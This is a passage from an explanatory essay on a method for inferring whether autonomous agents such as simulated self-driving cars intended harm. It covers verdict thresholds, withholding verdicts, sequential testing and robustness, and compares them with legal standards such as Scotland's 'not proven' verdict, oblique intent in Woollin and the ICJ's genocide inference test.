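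4. **Convert the probability into a score.** The city estimates that 5 per cent of the robots it investigates are harm-seeking, so it needs a likelihood ratio of 4 × 19, or 76. In tests, scores close to 0.75 are 15 times as common among harm-seeking robots as among others, and scores close to 0.9 are 76 times as common. The ratio keeps rising at higher scores, so the city sets the upper threshold at 0.9.
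5. **Publish the rules before scoring any robots.** The city announces the threshold, the comparison set and the reasons for both.

If a robot then injures someone and scores 0.88, the city cannot lower the threshold to fine its developer. It can look for other evidence of intent, or change the threshold for future cases.

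## When to withhold a verdict and gather more evidence

The city's delivery robot scored 0.88, just under the upper threshold of 0.9, so the city could not find that the robot had intended harm. But clearing it would have been odd. With only an upper threshold, the city would have to treat this robot the same as one that scored 0.05 and had done almost everything possible to avoid people.

### Why the method has three thresholds

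A lower threshold separates agents cleared by the evidence from agents still in doubt. The distinction matters because a developer could show a finding of no intent to insurers and customers, and a regulator might stop investigating a program that is still running in thousands of cars. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore require evidence for that finding instead of treating it as the default.

The agency threshold guards against extreme scores that mean little. For example, a car on ice could hardly have changed the probability of a collision, so a quotient of 1 would be poor evidence that it intended harm, and a quotient of 0 would be equally poor evidence that it didn't.

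When agency is too low for a verdict, it makes sense to look at situations where the agent would have had more influence. A case is harder to resolve when agency is high and the quotient is in the no-verdict band, between the lower and upper thresholds, because the agent had plenty of influence but didn't use it consistently to cause or prevent the harm. One driver in the car study stayed in the band no matter how many scenarios the researchers added.

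### Deriving the band from three costs

The rule for weighing errors can include the option of giving no verdict. As before, p is the probability of intent, F is the cost of a false finding and M is the cost of a missed one, which here means clearing an agent that intended the harm. W is the cost of withholding a verdict, including delay, further investigation and continued uncertainty for everyone involved. The expected costs are:

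- finding intent: (1 − p) × F
- finding no intent: p × M
- withholding a verdict: W

Suppose F is 10, M is 1 and W is 0.3. Finding no intent costs less than withholding when

p × 1 < 0.3, or p < 0.30

and finding intent costs less than withholding when

(1 − p) × 10 < 0.3, or p > 0.97

The tribunal should find no intent below 0.30, find intent above 0.97, and withhold a verdict in between.

| Probability of intent | Cost of finding intent | Cost of finding no intent | Cost of withholding | Best choice |
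|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 8.0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Find no intent |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Withhold |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.30 | Withhold |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.30 | Find intent |

If the tribunal had to choose between the two findings, it would find intent at any probability above 10/11, or about 0.91. It would therefore find against an agent with a 0.95 probability of intent. Here, though, it can avoid a 5 per cent risk of a very serious mistake by withholding a verdict.

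In general, the lower cut-off is W / M and the upper one is 1 − W / F, so the band narrows as withholding becomes more expensive. If W is 0.6, the band runs from 0.60 to 0.94. It vanishes when the two cut-offs meet:

W / M = 1 − W / F

W = (F × M) / (F + M)

With these costs, the tribunal should always reach a verdict if W, the cost of withholding one, is more than 10/11, or about 0.91. It should then use a single threshold, which is also 0.91. The cost and the threshold are equal only because M is 1.

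Engineers who design pattern-recognition systems call this a reject option. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for a system that can decline to classify something, treating all errors as equally bad. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that if each error carries a loss of 1 and withholding carries a loss of c, the band for withholding runs from c to 1 − c. It adds that the system only needs to know which side of each cut-off the probability falls on, not its exact value. Hu's *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) gives the formulas for unequal losses and credits Pietraszek with working out when withholding is worthwhile.

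The car study's thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 look like the ones Chow's rule gives when withholding a verdict is a quarter as bad as an error. But Chow's rule applies to probabilities, and the study's quotient isn't a probability. In the invented test, a high score meant a 52 per cent probability of intent in group A and 93 per cent in group B. A tribunal that withheld a verdict whenever the probability was between 0.30 and 0.97 would withhold one for a high score in either group.

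The base rate in group A was 5 per cent, which is already below 0.30, so the tribunal would find no intent before it looked at how an agent had behaved. It would need evidence with a likelihood ratio above 8 to move even to "no verdict". Cano Córdoba and colleagues' lower threshold is much stricter, because it requires evidence that the agent was avoiding the harm. That would be reasonable if clearing an agent should mean more than that agents of its kind rarely intend harm.

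W, the cost of withholding, may be the hardest cost to estimate. Hu notes that the circumstances may suggest costs for errors, but that the costs of withholding are generally unknown. W may also depend on whether the agent intended the harm. Suppose withholding costs 0.6 if it did, because the agent is still on the road, but only 0.1 if it did not. If p is the probability of intent, the expected cost of withholding is 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p), and the band in which withholding is the best choice runs from p = 0.20 to p = 0.94.

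A fixed W also doesn't account for what the tribunal might learn. If the probability of intent is 0.5, finding no intent has an expected loss of 0.5. A test that revealed the truth at a loss of 0.2 would be well worth running. If the test could not distinguish harm-seeking agents from others, the tribunal would incur the loss of 0.2 and still face an expected loss of 0.5.

### Making counterfactual scenarios

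Cano Córdoba describes three ways to generate counterfactual scenarios that are close to the actual events.

An expert can propose the scenarios. For the pedestrian case, the expert might ask what would have happened if the car had been going slower, if the pedestrian had been visible earlier or if the road had been in a different condition. The investigator then turns each question into a sequence of states in the model. This approach takes a lot of the expert's time.

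A computer can instead vary the background circumstances, such as the puddle and the parked truck, which stay the same throughout the event. An expert decides what counts as background and how far each circumstance may vary. The car's positions and speeds and the pedestrian's positions remain exactly as they were. The computer accepts a new sequence only if every step is possible in the model and the sequence still ends in a collision.

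The computer can also use a measure of distance between states, and accept sequences in which every state is close enough to the corresponding actual one. If no measure is obvious, it can calculate one from the model by treating states as close when similar things are likely to happen next. These calculations take a lot of computation, and it may be hard to explain to a court why two situations count as similar. In a poster, Cano Córdoba and colleagues recommend keeping a person involved in generating scenarios.

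When the method varies the background, it keeps the recorded events rather than simulating them again. If the road is changed to dry, for example, the car still moves at the recorded speeds and hits the pedestrian, even though a cautious car would probably have stopped in time. Each step only has to be possible under some action, not necessarily the one the car would have chosen. The method then calculates what the car's policy would lead to from each state, which shows how the car would behave in that situation but not whether it would get there. A car that learned to drive by trial and error might have had little training in some of these situations, so its behaviour in them could be poor evidence of its aims.

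### Pooling the results and deciding when to stop

The investigator adds scenarios in batches of a fixed size and combines them with the actual events. After each batch, they apply the usual decision rule to the combined agency and quotient. They stop when the rule gives a verdict or the number of scenarios exceeds the user's limit.

Combined agency is the average agency over all the sequences. The thesis is less clear about how to combine the quotients. Its general definition weights each state by its agency, but its description of the loop refers only to the average quotient. Suppose the actual events have a quotient of 0.73 and agency of 0.18, and one scenario has a quotient of 0.9 and agency of 0.7. The plain average of the quotients is 0.82, while the weighted average is 0.87.

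Weighting also makes the actual events count for less as the investigator adds scenarios in which the car had more influence. The actual events have a fifth of the weight in this example, but would have less than 2 per cent with 21 sequences and a mean agency of 0.50, as at the end of the car study.

### What the loop found in the car study

Cano Córdoba and colleagues varied five circumstances at the crossing. The slippery stretch could begin between the 10-metre and 30-metre marks and end between the 35-metre and 55-metre marks. Its slipperiness ranged from 1 (not slippery) to 4, compared with 2.5 in the actual events. The pedestrian's heedlessness ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and the truck was either present or absent. The researchers chose values uniformly at random from these ranges, in batches of five.

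The table shows the results for the car programmed to hit the pedestrian if it got the opportunity. The scenario counts include the actual events, and the figures for 6 or more scenarios are averages over five runs.

| Scenarios | Quotient | Agency | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 | |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 53 seconds |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 147 seconds |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 227 seconds |
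| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 318 seconds |

With 21 scenarios, the car reached both the upper threshold of 0.75 and the agency threshold of 0.5, so the method correctly found evidence of intent. The method needed 26 scenarios to find no intent in a car that the researchers had designed to be cautious, which had a quotient of 0.14 and agency of 0.50.

The harm-seeking car's quotient had already passed 0.75 after the first batch, so the loop continued only because agency was too low. With an agency threshold of 0.4, the loop would have stopped at 11 scenarios. Agency was generally highest when the road was less slippery, the truck was gone and the pedestrian was less careful, because the car then had more control over whether it hit her.

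The averages imply that agency was about 0.36 in the first batch of new scenarios and about 0.57 in each of the other three. If the researchers drew every batch uniformly from the same ranges, average agency should have been similar across them. Neither version of the study explains the difference.

The car's agency in the actual collision was still 0.18, despite the final agency of 0.50. The verdict describes how the car tends to behave in collisions at crossings like this one, which is useful to a regulator because the same program will drive at other crossings. A court deciding whether the car intended to injure this particular pedestrian would have to infer that it was pursuing the same aim when it had much less control.

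### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that also gathers evidence until it reaches an upper or lower limit. The investigator starts with a likelihood ratio of 1 and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each new observation. The limits depend on how many errors the investigator will tolerate:

upper limit = (1 − rate of missed findings) / rate of false findings

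lower limit = rate of missed findings / (1 − rate of false findings)

If the investigator accepts wrongly finding intent in 1 per cent of agents that lack it and missing it in 10 per cent of agents that have it, the upper limit is 0.9 / 0.01, or 90, and the lower limit is 0.1 / 0.99, or about 0.10.

Any series of observations that brings the ratio to the upper limit of 90 is 90 times as probable if the agent intended the harm as if it did not. The test therefore reaches that limit 90 times as often for harm-seeking agents as for others. If it does so for 90 per cent of harm-seeking agents, it does so for 1 per cent of the others.

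Suppose harm-seeking cars speed up near a pedestrian in 60 per cent of test drives, other cars do so in 20 per cent, and the drives are independent. Each drive then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3 if the car speeds up and by 0.5 if it doesn't. If a car speeds up in every drive except the third, the ratio after each drive is 3, 9, 4.5, 13.5, 40.5 and 121.5, and the investigator finds intent after the sixth. If a car never speeds up, the investigator finds no intent after four drives, when the ratio falls to 0.06.

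In the example, the ratio jumped from 40.5 to 121.5, passing the limit of 90. Wald's formulas assume that the ratio lands exactly on a limit, so they are only approximate, as Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*. The true rate of false findings could be as high as 1.1 per cent, or that of missed findings as high as 10.1 per cent, although the two rates cannot add up to more than 11 per cent. Limits of 100 and 0.10 would keep both rates at or below the original targets, but might require more observations. If the investigator can calculate the limits that give exactly the target rates, no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

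Even if the test's error rates stay exactly within their limits, more than 1 per cent of its findings of intent may be false. In group A, with 100 harm-seeking agents and 1,900 others, the test would produce 90 correct findings and 19 false ones, so 17 per cent of the findings would be false. Choosing which error rates to tolerate still requires a base rate and a view of how bad each error is.

### Why the loop has no such guarantee

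Cano Córdoba and colleagues' loop resembles Wald's test, but it averages quotients instead of multiplying likelihood ratios. An investigator can't tell from a combined quotient of 0.84 how many times more probable the results are if the car intended the harm than if it didn't. Adding scenarios makes the average more stable but may not strengthen the evidence. If a reckless car scored 0.76 in every scenario, the investigator would wrongly find intent, however many scenarios the loop ran.

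Calibrating the score for each scenario would not be enough, because the scenarios are not independent. The investigator builds them all around one collision and tests the same policy in each. A car that accelerates towards a pedestrian when the puddle begins at 20 metres will probably do the same when it begins at 21. If five almost identical scenarios each had a likelihood ratio of 3, multiplying the ratios would give 243, but the true ratio for all five together might be little more than 3.

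Evidence doesn't have to be independent for a sequential test to work. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes ways of measuring evidence that remain valid whenever the investigator stops. It explains the idea with a gambler who bets against a hypothesis at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. The hypothesis could be that an agent did not intend harm. If it is true, a gambler who starts with £1 has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching £100. To apply this to the loop, researchers would need to know how well an agent's scores in some scenarios predict its score in the next, both for agents that intend harm and for those that don't.

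Stopping when the results look convincing is a well-known source of error in research. Ramdas and colleagues cite a study that claimed benefits from "power posing". Its lead author later disavowed the conclusion, partly because the team had checked the results after about 25 subjects and then again after adding groups of 10, 7 and 5.

The loop is less vulnerable to this problem because its average settles as scenarios accumulate, but it can still stop too early. Suppose a car's average quotient over all possible scenarios is 0.72, and its agency is high enough for a verdict. If its results varied as much between runs as those in the car study, its quotient would have about a one in six chance of reaching 0.75 after the first batch, in which case the loop would stop with a finding of intent.

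Investigators could reduce this risk by choosing the number of scenarios in advance and applying the thresholds only once. In the car study, 100 scenarios would have taken about half an hour of computing, so there was little reason to stop early.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues also suggest that investigators could favour scenarios with high agency. This is less open to abuse than choosing scenarios with high quotients, because agency depends on the model and the comparison set but not on the agent's behaviour. It can still change the verdict. For example, if half the possible scenarios have agency of 0.2 and half have agency of 0.8, and a car's quotient is 0.3 in the low-agency scenarios and 0.8 in the high-agency ones, its average quotient is 0.55 across all scenarios but 0.8 across the high-agency ones alone.

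| Share of high-agency scenarios used | Agency | Weighted quotient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 | No verdict |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.77 | Finding of intent |

The car's policy is the same in both rows. The weighted quotient already gives more influence to scenarios with high agency, so selecting more of them increases their influence a second time. The same bias could wrongly clear a car that behaved more safely when it had more control.

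These scenarios are worth examining because a car waiting for an opportunity to hit someone is most likely to show that intent when it gets one. Investigators could use them more safely by fixing the rule for selecting scenarios in advance and setting the thresholds from tests that used the same rule.

### Scotland's "not proven" verdict

Juries in Scottish criminal courts could long choose a third verdict, "not proven", for cases that fell between "guilty" and "not guilty". Like "not guilty", it was an acquittal, and a popular saying defined it as "not guilty, but don't do it again". The verdict was about 300 years old, and the novelist Walter Scott called it "that bastard verdict", according to Boing Boing's *Scotland abolished its 300-year-old 'not proven' verdict*.

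The case for a third verdict is that it can let a jury describe the evidence more accurately. A jury may think the defendant is probably guilty but not be sure enough to convict. If it has to say "not guilty", nobody can distinguish its conclusion from that of a jury convinced the defendant was innocent. A third verdict also gives jurors who are reluctant to clear someone an alternative to convicting on weak evidence.

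The Scottish Government argued in *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025) that the not proven verdict was widely misunderstood and had no definition in statute. The verdict could also deny complainers closure and leave the accused with a lingering stigma.

The Scottish Parliament's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* abolished the "not proven" verdict for new trials from 1 January 2026. Members had passed the bill by 71 votes to 46, as STV News reported in *Scotland's not proven verdict abolished in all new trials* (2026). A conviction now requires at least two-thirds of the jury, or ten of 15 jurors, up from eight. This could help protect defendants if some jurors who would have chosen "not proven" now vote to convict.

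The Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) expressed significant concerns about removing the "not proven" verdict. It also explained that the verdict remains available only in trials where, before 1 January, the indictment had been read to the jury or, in less serious cases without a jury, the first witness had been sworn in.

A "not proven" verdict had many of the drawbacks of withholding judgement, but it ended the case instead of leading to more evidence. For example, one jury returned it for a man accused of murdering Amanda Duffy, a 19-year-old student, in 1992. Prosecutors later asked to try him again using new evidence, but the courts refused in 2016.

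Withholding a verdict makes more sense in Cano Córdoba and colleagues' method, as long as useful scenarios are left to examine. But once the loop reaches its limit, the developer is in much the same position as a defendant after a "not proven" verdict. The stakeholders should agree in advance what will happen to unresolved cases. They could close such a case without a finding of intent and decide separately whether the developer was reckless or negligent. If they only announced "not enough evidence", the developer might face the same stigma that the Scottish Government wanted to end.

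## How the verdict on a borderline agent changes with the threshold

In the car study, the loop reached its limit without a verdict on one of the three drivers. All three face the same crossing, pedestrian and collision. The opportunistic hitter is programmed to hit the pedestrian if it gets the chance, the reckless driver completely disregards where the pedestrian is, and the third driver is cautious.

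In the original sequence of events, the drivers look so alike that Cano Córdoba considers it impossible to tell them apart with confidence. One scenario that gave the car more influence was enough to separate them. The table shows each driver's results when the loop stopped, using the study's thresholds of 0.25 (lower), 0.75 (upper) and 0.5 (agency).

| Driver | Scenarios | Quotient | Agency | Verdict |
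|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic hitter | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intent |
| Reckless | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | No verdict |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | No intent |

The hitter's figures here differ slightly from the 0.84 and 0.50 given earlier, which were averages over five runs. The new figures probably come from a single run.

Multiplying the quotient by agency gives the amount by which each driver raised the probability of a collision above the minimum. On average, the hitter added about 45 percentage points out of a possible 52, the reckless driver 34 out of 64, and the cautious driver 7 out of 50. The reckless driver was therefore a serious danger to the pedestrian, even though the method produced no verdict on it.

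### Moving the thresholds

The next table applies other thresholds to the same final figures.

| Lower | Upper | Agency | Hitter | Reckless | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Intent | No verdict | No intent |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Intent | Intent | No intent |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.50 | No verdict | No verdict | No intent |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Intent | No intent | No intent |
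| 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Intent | No verdict | No verdict |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.55 | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.55 | No verdict | Intent | No verdict |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.55 | No verdict | No intent | No verdict |

With an upper threshold of 0.5 and an agency threshold of 0.55, the investigator finds intent only in the reckless driver and clears the car that was built to hit people. With a lower threshold of 0.55 and the same agency threshold, the investigator clears only the reckless driver.

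These odd results arise partly because the table keeps the figures fixed, whereas in practice changing a threshold would also change when the loop stopped. Agency doesn't depend on who is driving, so the hitter's agency was lower than the reckless driver's only because they went through different scenarios. With an agency threshold of 0.55, the loop would have continued past 21 scenarios, and after 100 the hitter's agency would probably have been close to the reckless driver's 0.64. The investigator would then have found intent in the hitter too.

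With an upper threshold of 0.9, the loop might not have reached a verdict on the hitter however long it ran. In the five-run averages, each batch raised the hitter's quotient by less than the previous batch did, so the quotient might have levelled off below 0.9.

A lower threshold of 0.55 is hard to defend because it would clear the reckless driver, whose quotient is 0.53 for hitting the pedestrian and 1 − 0.53, or 0.47, for avoiding her. The car's behaviour therefore fits an aim to hit her slightly better than an aim to avoid her. An upper threshold of 0.5 has a similar problem, because it would allow a finding of intent even though the car's behaviour fits the two aims almost equally well.

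The reckless driver's result is the hardest of the three to change by moving one threshold, because an investigator would have to lower the upper threshold by 0.22 or raise the lower one by 0.28. The hitter would lose its verdict if the agency threshold rose by more than 0.02, and the cautious driver would lose its verdict if that threshold rose at all. But with a single cut-off of 0.5 instead of a band, the reckless driver would be only 0.03 from the opposite verdict.

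### Why more scenarios did not settle the reckless case

The reckless driver's average quotient seems to settle at about 0.53 as scenarios accumulate. More scenarios from the same ranges would make the investigator surer of that figure but wouldn't move it out of the no-verdict band.

Random variation was also unlikely to produce a verdict against the reckless driver. After the first batch, the hitter's quotient had a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs. If the driver's quotient varied as much, it would have had to be about seven standard deviations above its average to reach 0.75.

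The scenarios may also have been poorly suited to distinguishing intent from recklessness or negligence. Cano Córdoba expects an intentionally harmful driver to behave very differently while the pedestrian is far from crossing, because it would be waiting for her to become vulnerable. A reckless or negligent driver would not care where she was. An investigator could test this directly by moving the pedestrian and watching how the car responds, but the study kept her recorded positions the same in every scenario.

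A well-chosen change to a scenario can be more informative than many random ones. Judson and colleagues needed only two altered scenarios to distinguish their reasonable, impatient and crash-seeking cars, because they chose changes that the three would respond to differently.

At this crossing, an investigator could do without sampling, because the model is small enough for a computer to check whether the car's action ever changes when only the pedestrian's position does. If it never does, the car's behaviour doesn't depend on where she is. That would rule out an attacker that waits for a chance to hit a pedestrian, but not one that somebody built to speed through every crossing in the hope of hitting someone.

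### Two readings of 0.53

Cano Córdoba and colleagues write that the reckless driver shows evidence of intentionally hitting the pedestrian "in a lower magnitude", which may or may not be enough depending on the thresholds. If a quotient of 0.53 is therefore weak evidence of intent, a tribunal with a less demanding standard could reasonably act on it. The thesis repeats this description but adds that negligence and recklessness can also appear as mid-range quotients, especially in counterfactual scenarios. On that reading, 0.53 is good evidence of recklessness or negligence rather than intent, and lowering the threshold would produce a false finding.

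In this case the second reading is correct, because the researchers designed the driver to be reckless. An investigator who didn't know that would have to ask how often each kind of agent ends up with a score in the middle. Suppose that 5 per cent of harm-seeking agents, 40 per cent of reckless ones and 2 per cent of cautious ones score between 0.45 and 0.60 after 100 scenarios. In group A from the earlier invented example, the results would be:

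| | Agents | Scores from 0.45 to 0.60 | Share of those scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-seeking | 100 | 5 | 2% |
| Reckless | 500 | 200 | 86% |
| Cautious | 1,400 | 28 | 12% |

The probability of intent was 5 per cent before the score was considered. A middling score of 0.53 lowers it to 2 per cent, so with these figures the score is evidence against intent. The score would still favour intent if the only alternative were a cautious driver, so the first reading holds only if reckless drivers are ignored.

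Clumsy attackers and attackers with several goals may also score in the middle. If they were common enough, a score of 0.53 would be stronger evidence of intent.

The average also hides how the score varies. Suppose half the scenarios include the parked truck, and agency is the same in all of them. A driver with a quotient of 0.53 in every scenario would have the same average as one that scored 0.96 with the truck there and 0.10 without it. The second driver might be an attacker that strikes only when it has cover, or a car whose cameras miss people standing behind large vehicles. An investigator could tell these apart by moving the truck to where it hid the car from witnesses but didn't hide the pedestrian from the car. An attacker looking for cover would still be dangerous, while a car with poor cameras would stop for the pedestrian.

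Even a convincing case against intent would not show whether the car was reckless or merely negligent, which depends on whether it was aware of the risk. A car that ignores the pedestrian's position may have detected her and given her no weight, or may never have registered her, and its quotient would be the same either way. Evidence of the maker's awareness is probably in the design records, which could show whether engineers knew the car took no account of pedestrians.

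### How the comparison set and the scenarios can flip a verdict

An investigator can also change the verdict on the reckless driver without changing a threshold. Suppose the driver's average probability of a collision is 0.54, and the probability ranges from 0.20 to 0.84 across the allowed policies. These invented figures reproduce the driver's quotient of 0.53 and agency of 0.64. The table treats them as if they came from a single state and applies the study's original thresholds.

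| Change to the comparison set | Lowest | Highest | Quotient | Agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.64 | No verdict |
| Add cars that never move | 0 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.84 | No verdict |
| Add cars that never move and exclude cars that mount the pavement | 0 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.70 | Intent |
| Exclude very slow cars and add cars that chase pedestrians | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.60 | No intent |

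The driver does the same thing in all four rows, but lawyers could make reasonable-sounding arguments for opposite verdicts. The injured pedestrian's lawyer could argue that a car can always stay parked and that no real car mounts the pavement. The manufacturer's lawyer could argue that nobody would buy a car that crawls and that the worst possible car would chase people.

The study's 15-metre rule for when a car may stop can be disputed in the same way. Cano Córdoba and colleagues report results only for that distance, so nobody can tell from their figures whether 10 or 20 metres would have changed the results.

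The choice of scenarios can matter just as much. Suppose the reckless driver's results differed between the more careful and the more heedless pedestrians as follows:

| Pedestrians | Quotient | Agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| More careful | 0.20 | 0.55 | No intent |
| More heedless | 0.77 | 0.73 | Intent |
| Both, in equal numbers | 0.53 | 0.64 | No verdict |

This pattern is plausible for a driver that is equally indifferent to careful and heedless pedestrians. Careful people keep out of its way, so it seldom hits them, and a car would have to chase them to do much more harm. Heedless people walk in front of it, so driving on is nearly as dangerous as trying to hit them.

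Recklessness has no fixed place on the scale. Cano Córdoba's suggestion that it appears as a mid-range quotient may be true of this crossing with this mix of pedestrians, but an indifferent driver could score high or low elsewhere. A tribunal that treated every score from 0.4 to 0.6 as recklessness would be relying on whichever scenarios somebody happened to choose.

The range of scenarios should match the purpose of the verdict. A regulator who wants to know how the car behaves in general should use the mix of pedestrians found on real streets. A court judging one collision should stay close to what is known about the person who was hit. If witnesses say she looked both ways and waited, the court can learn little about this collision from scenarios full of careless pedestrians.

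### Reporting how robust a verdict is

A verdict is robust if it stays the same under every reasonable choice that the investigator could have made. Readers can't judge this from the word "intent" or from a quotient alone. An investigator could report it as follows:

1. Before scoring the agent, publish the main settings and a short list of acceptable alternatives. The list should cover the thresholds, the comparison set, the scenarios and the point at which the sequence of events begins.
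2. Report the verdict under the main settings, together with the quotient, the agency and the number of scenarios.
3. State the thresholds at which the verdict would change.
4. Run the same number of scenarios several times with fresh random choices, and report how often each verdict occurs.
5. Recalculate the scores for each alternative comparison set, range of scenarios and starting point, first one at a time and then together.
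6. Do the same for uncertain parts of the model, such as how slippery the road was.
7. Name any choice that changes the verdict, and explain why the main setting is better than the alternative.

For the hitter, step 3 would give "intent, for any upper threshold up to 0.86 and any agency threshold up to 0.52". Step 4 would show that the agency margin is narrow. Over five runs with 21 scenarios, the hitter's agency averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so some runs may well have ended just below the threshold of 0.5. Narrow margins are likely because the loop stops as soon as the last requirement is met. Running all 100 scenarios would give a much wider margin if agency rose to about 0.64.

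Combining the changes in step 5 is important because two changes together can flip a verdict that neither would flip alone. Adding cars that never move did not produce a finding of intent for the reckless driver. Excluding cars that mount the pavement would not have produced one either, since it would have raised the driver's quotient to 0.68 and left its agency at 0.50. Making both changes produced a finding of intent.

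It is better to report the points at which the verdict changes than the share of settings that give the same verdict, because that share depends on which settings the investigator lists. With upper thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, lower thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and agency thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the hitter's final figures lead to a finding of intent in 24 of the 48 combinations. Changing the agency thresholds to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 raises that number to 36, but the points at which the verdict changes stay the same.

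The list of alternatives also has to be short. Almost no finding would meet an upper threshold of 0.99, and a defence lawyer who could add settings after seeing the scores would always find one that helped. If the verdict changes under any of the agreed alternatives, the tribunal should still apply the main settings, but it might reasonably hesitate to impose a severe penalty.

A robust verdict can still be wrong. The car that misreads speed signs would look like a deliberate speeder under almost any thresholds.

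### How certain a side effect must seem

English murder law lets a jury find that a defendant intended a harm he foresaw but did not want, provided the harm seemed certain enough to him. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and it resembles what the *Model Penal Code* calls knowledge.

In *R v Woollin* (1998), the defendant lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the boy's skull and killing him. Murder requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury. The prosecution did not claim that Woollin had wanted either, so the charge depended on what he had foreseen. The jury convicted him of murder after the trial judge told them they could find intent if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury.

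The House of Lords, then the highest court in the country, replaced the conviction with one for manslaughter. It held that jurors may find intent in such a case only if they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant appreciated this.

An earlier case, *Hyam v DPP* (1974), allowed a lower degree of foresight. A woman set fire to a rival's house, killing two children, and said she had only meant to frighten the rival. The House of Lords upheld her murder conviction, although the trial judge had asked the jury only whether she knew that serious injury was highly probable.

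Suppose Woollin's jurors were sure he had foreseen serious injury and had only to decide how likely he had thought it was. The courts don't attach numbers to these phrases, so the percentages are only illustrations.

| Chance of serious injury that Woollin foresaw | "Substantial risk" | "Highly probable" | "Virtual certainty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | May find intent | No intent | No intent |
| 80% | May find intent | May find intent | No intent |
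| 99.9% | May find intent | May find intent | May find intent |

The jurors are equally sure of the facts in every row, so the differences come from the meaning of intent, not the standard of proof. Lowering the upper threshold on a score lets a tribunal find intent on weaker evidence, whereas lowering the required degree of foresight lets it find intent in someone with a less culpable state of mind.

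The argument for requiring less foresight is that someone who knows he will probably maim a child and goes ahead anyway may seem almost as bad as someone who wants to maim one. In the sorting experiments described earlier, people punished knowing and reckless harm about equally. The House of Lords objected that "substantial risk" blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and therefore between murder and manslaughter. The objection is strong because the phrase is so close to the *Model Penal Code*'s definition of recklessness.

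Virtual certainty of harm is easier to connect with intention than a high probability is. A driver who ploughs through a packed crossing because she is late can't do so without hitting people, so by choosing to drive through she accepts hitting them. If the chance of hitting someone were 80 per cent, she could still hope that everyone would get out of the way.

In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal treated the Woollin test as a rule about evidence. Jurors who are sure the defendant foresaw that death was virtually certain may infer that he intended it, but they don't have to. Two juries could therefore agree about everything a defendant foresaw and still return different verdicts.

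The reckless driver in the car study would probably not meet the Woollin test. Its quotient of 0.53 does not mean that it foresaw a 53 per cent chance of a collision. If the study weighted the quotients by agency, the driver raised the probability of a collision by an average of 0.34 above the minimum. The minimum averaged at most 0.36, because the highest probability was 0.64 above it and can't exceed 1. The driver's average probability of a collision was therefore between 0.34 and 0.70, well short of a virtual certainty.

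The probability of a collision could be much higher at a particular moment than on average, for instance when the car was already too close to stop. A court would then have to decide whether the car appreciated that a collision was virtually certain. A program that completely ignores the pedestrian's position may have nothing that corresponds to appreciating the danger.

### When intent must be the only reasonable inference

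The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles legal disputes between states, has a very demanding test for proving genocide. Under the Genocide Convention, acts such as killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group count as genocide only if the perpetrator intends to destroy the group "in whole or in part". States rarely announce this intent, so the court usually has to infer it from what they did.

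In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the International Court of Justice held that it could infer intent to destroy a group from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference could reasonably be drawn. It found that both sides had committed serious crimes, but it dismissed both states' claims because neither side had been shown to have that intent. Expelling a population can involve terrible violence without an intent to destroy the group. If an intent only to expel the group could reasonably explain the evidence, the court cannot infer genocidal intent, even if genocidal intent is the more probable explanation.

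One judge in that case, Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, dissented, arguing that the threshold was too high and out of line with the practice of international criminal tribunals. Six states later proposed a more flexible reading when they intervened in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, a case about Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom's *Joint Declaration of Intervention* (2023) accepts the test but warns against making findings of genocide "near-impossible". It makes three proposals:

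- The court should first discard any alternative explanation that the evidence doesn't reasonably support, and apply the test only to those that remain.
- The test should apply only to inferences from a pattern of conduct, and not when the court also relies on other things, such as the scale and severity of the acts.
- The court should consider all the evidence together instead of asking whether each act proves intent by itself.

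The third proposal is the easiest to defend, because several pieces of evidence that are each inconclusive can be very strong together, as they were in the case against Paul Doyle. The second proposal could make the test almost irrelevant, since a court could draw inferences from the scale and severity of nearly any large campaign of violence.

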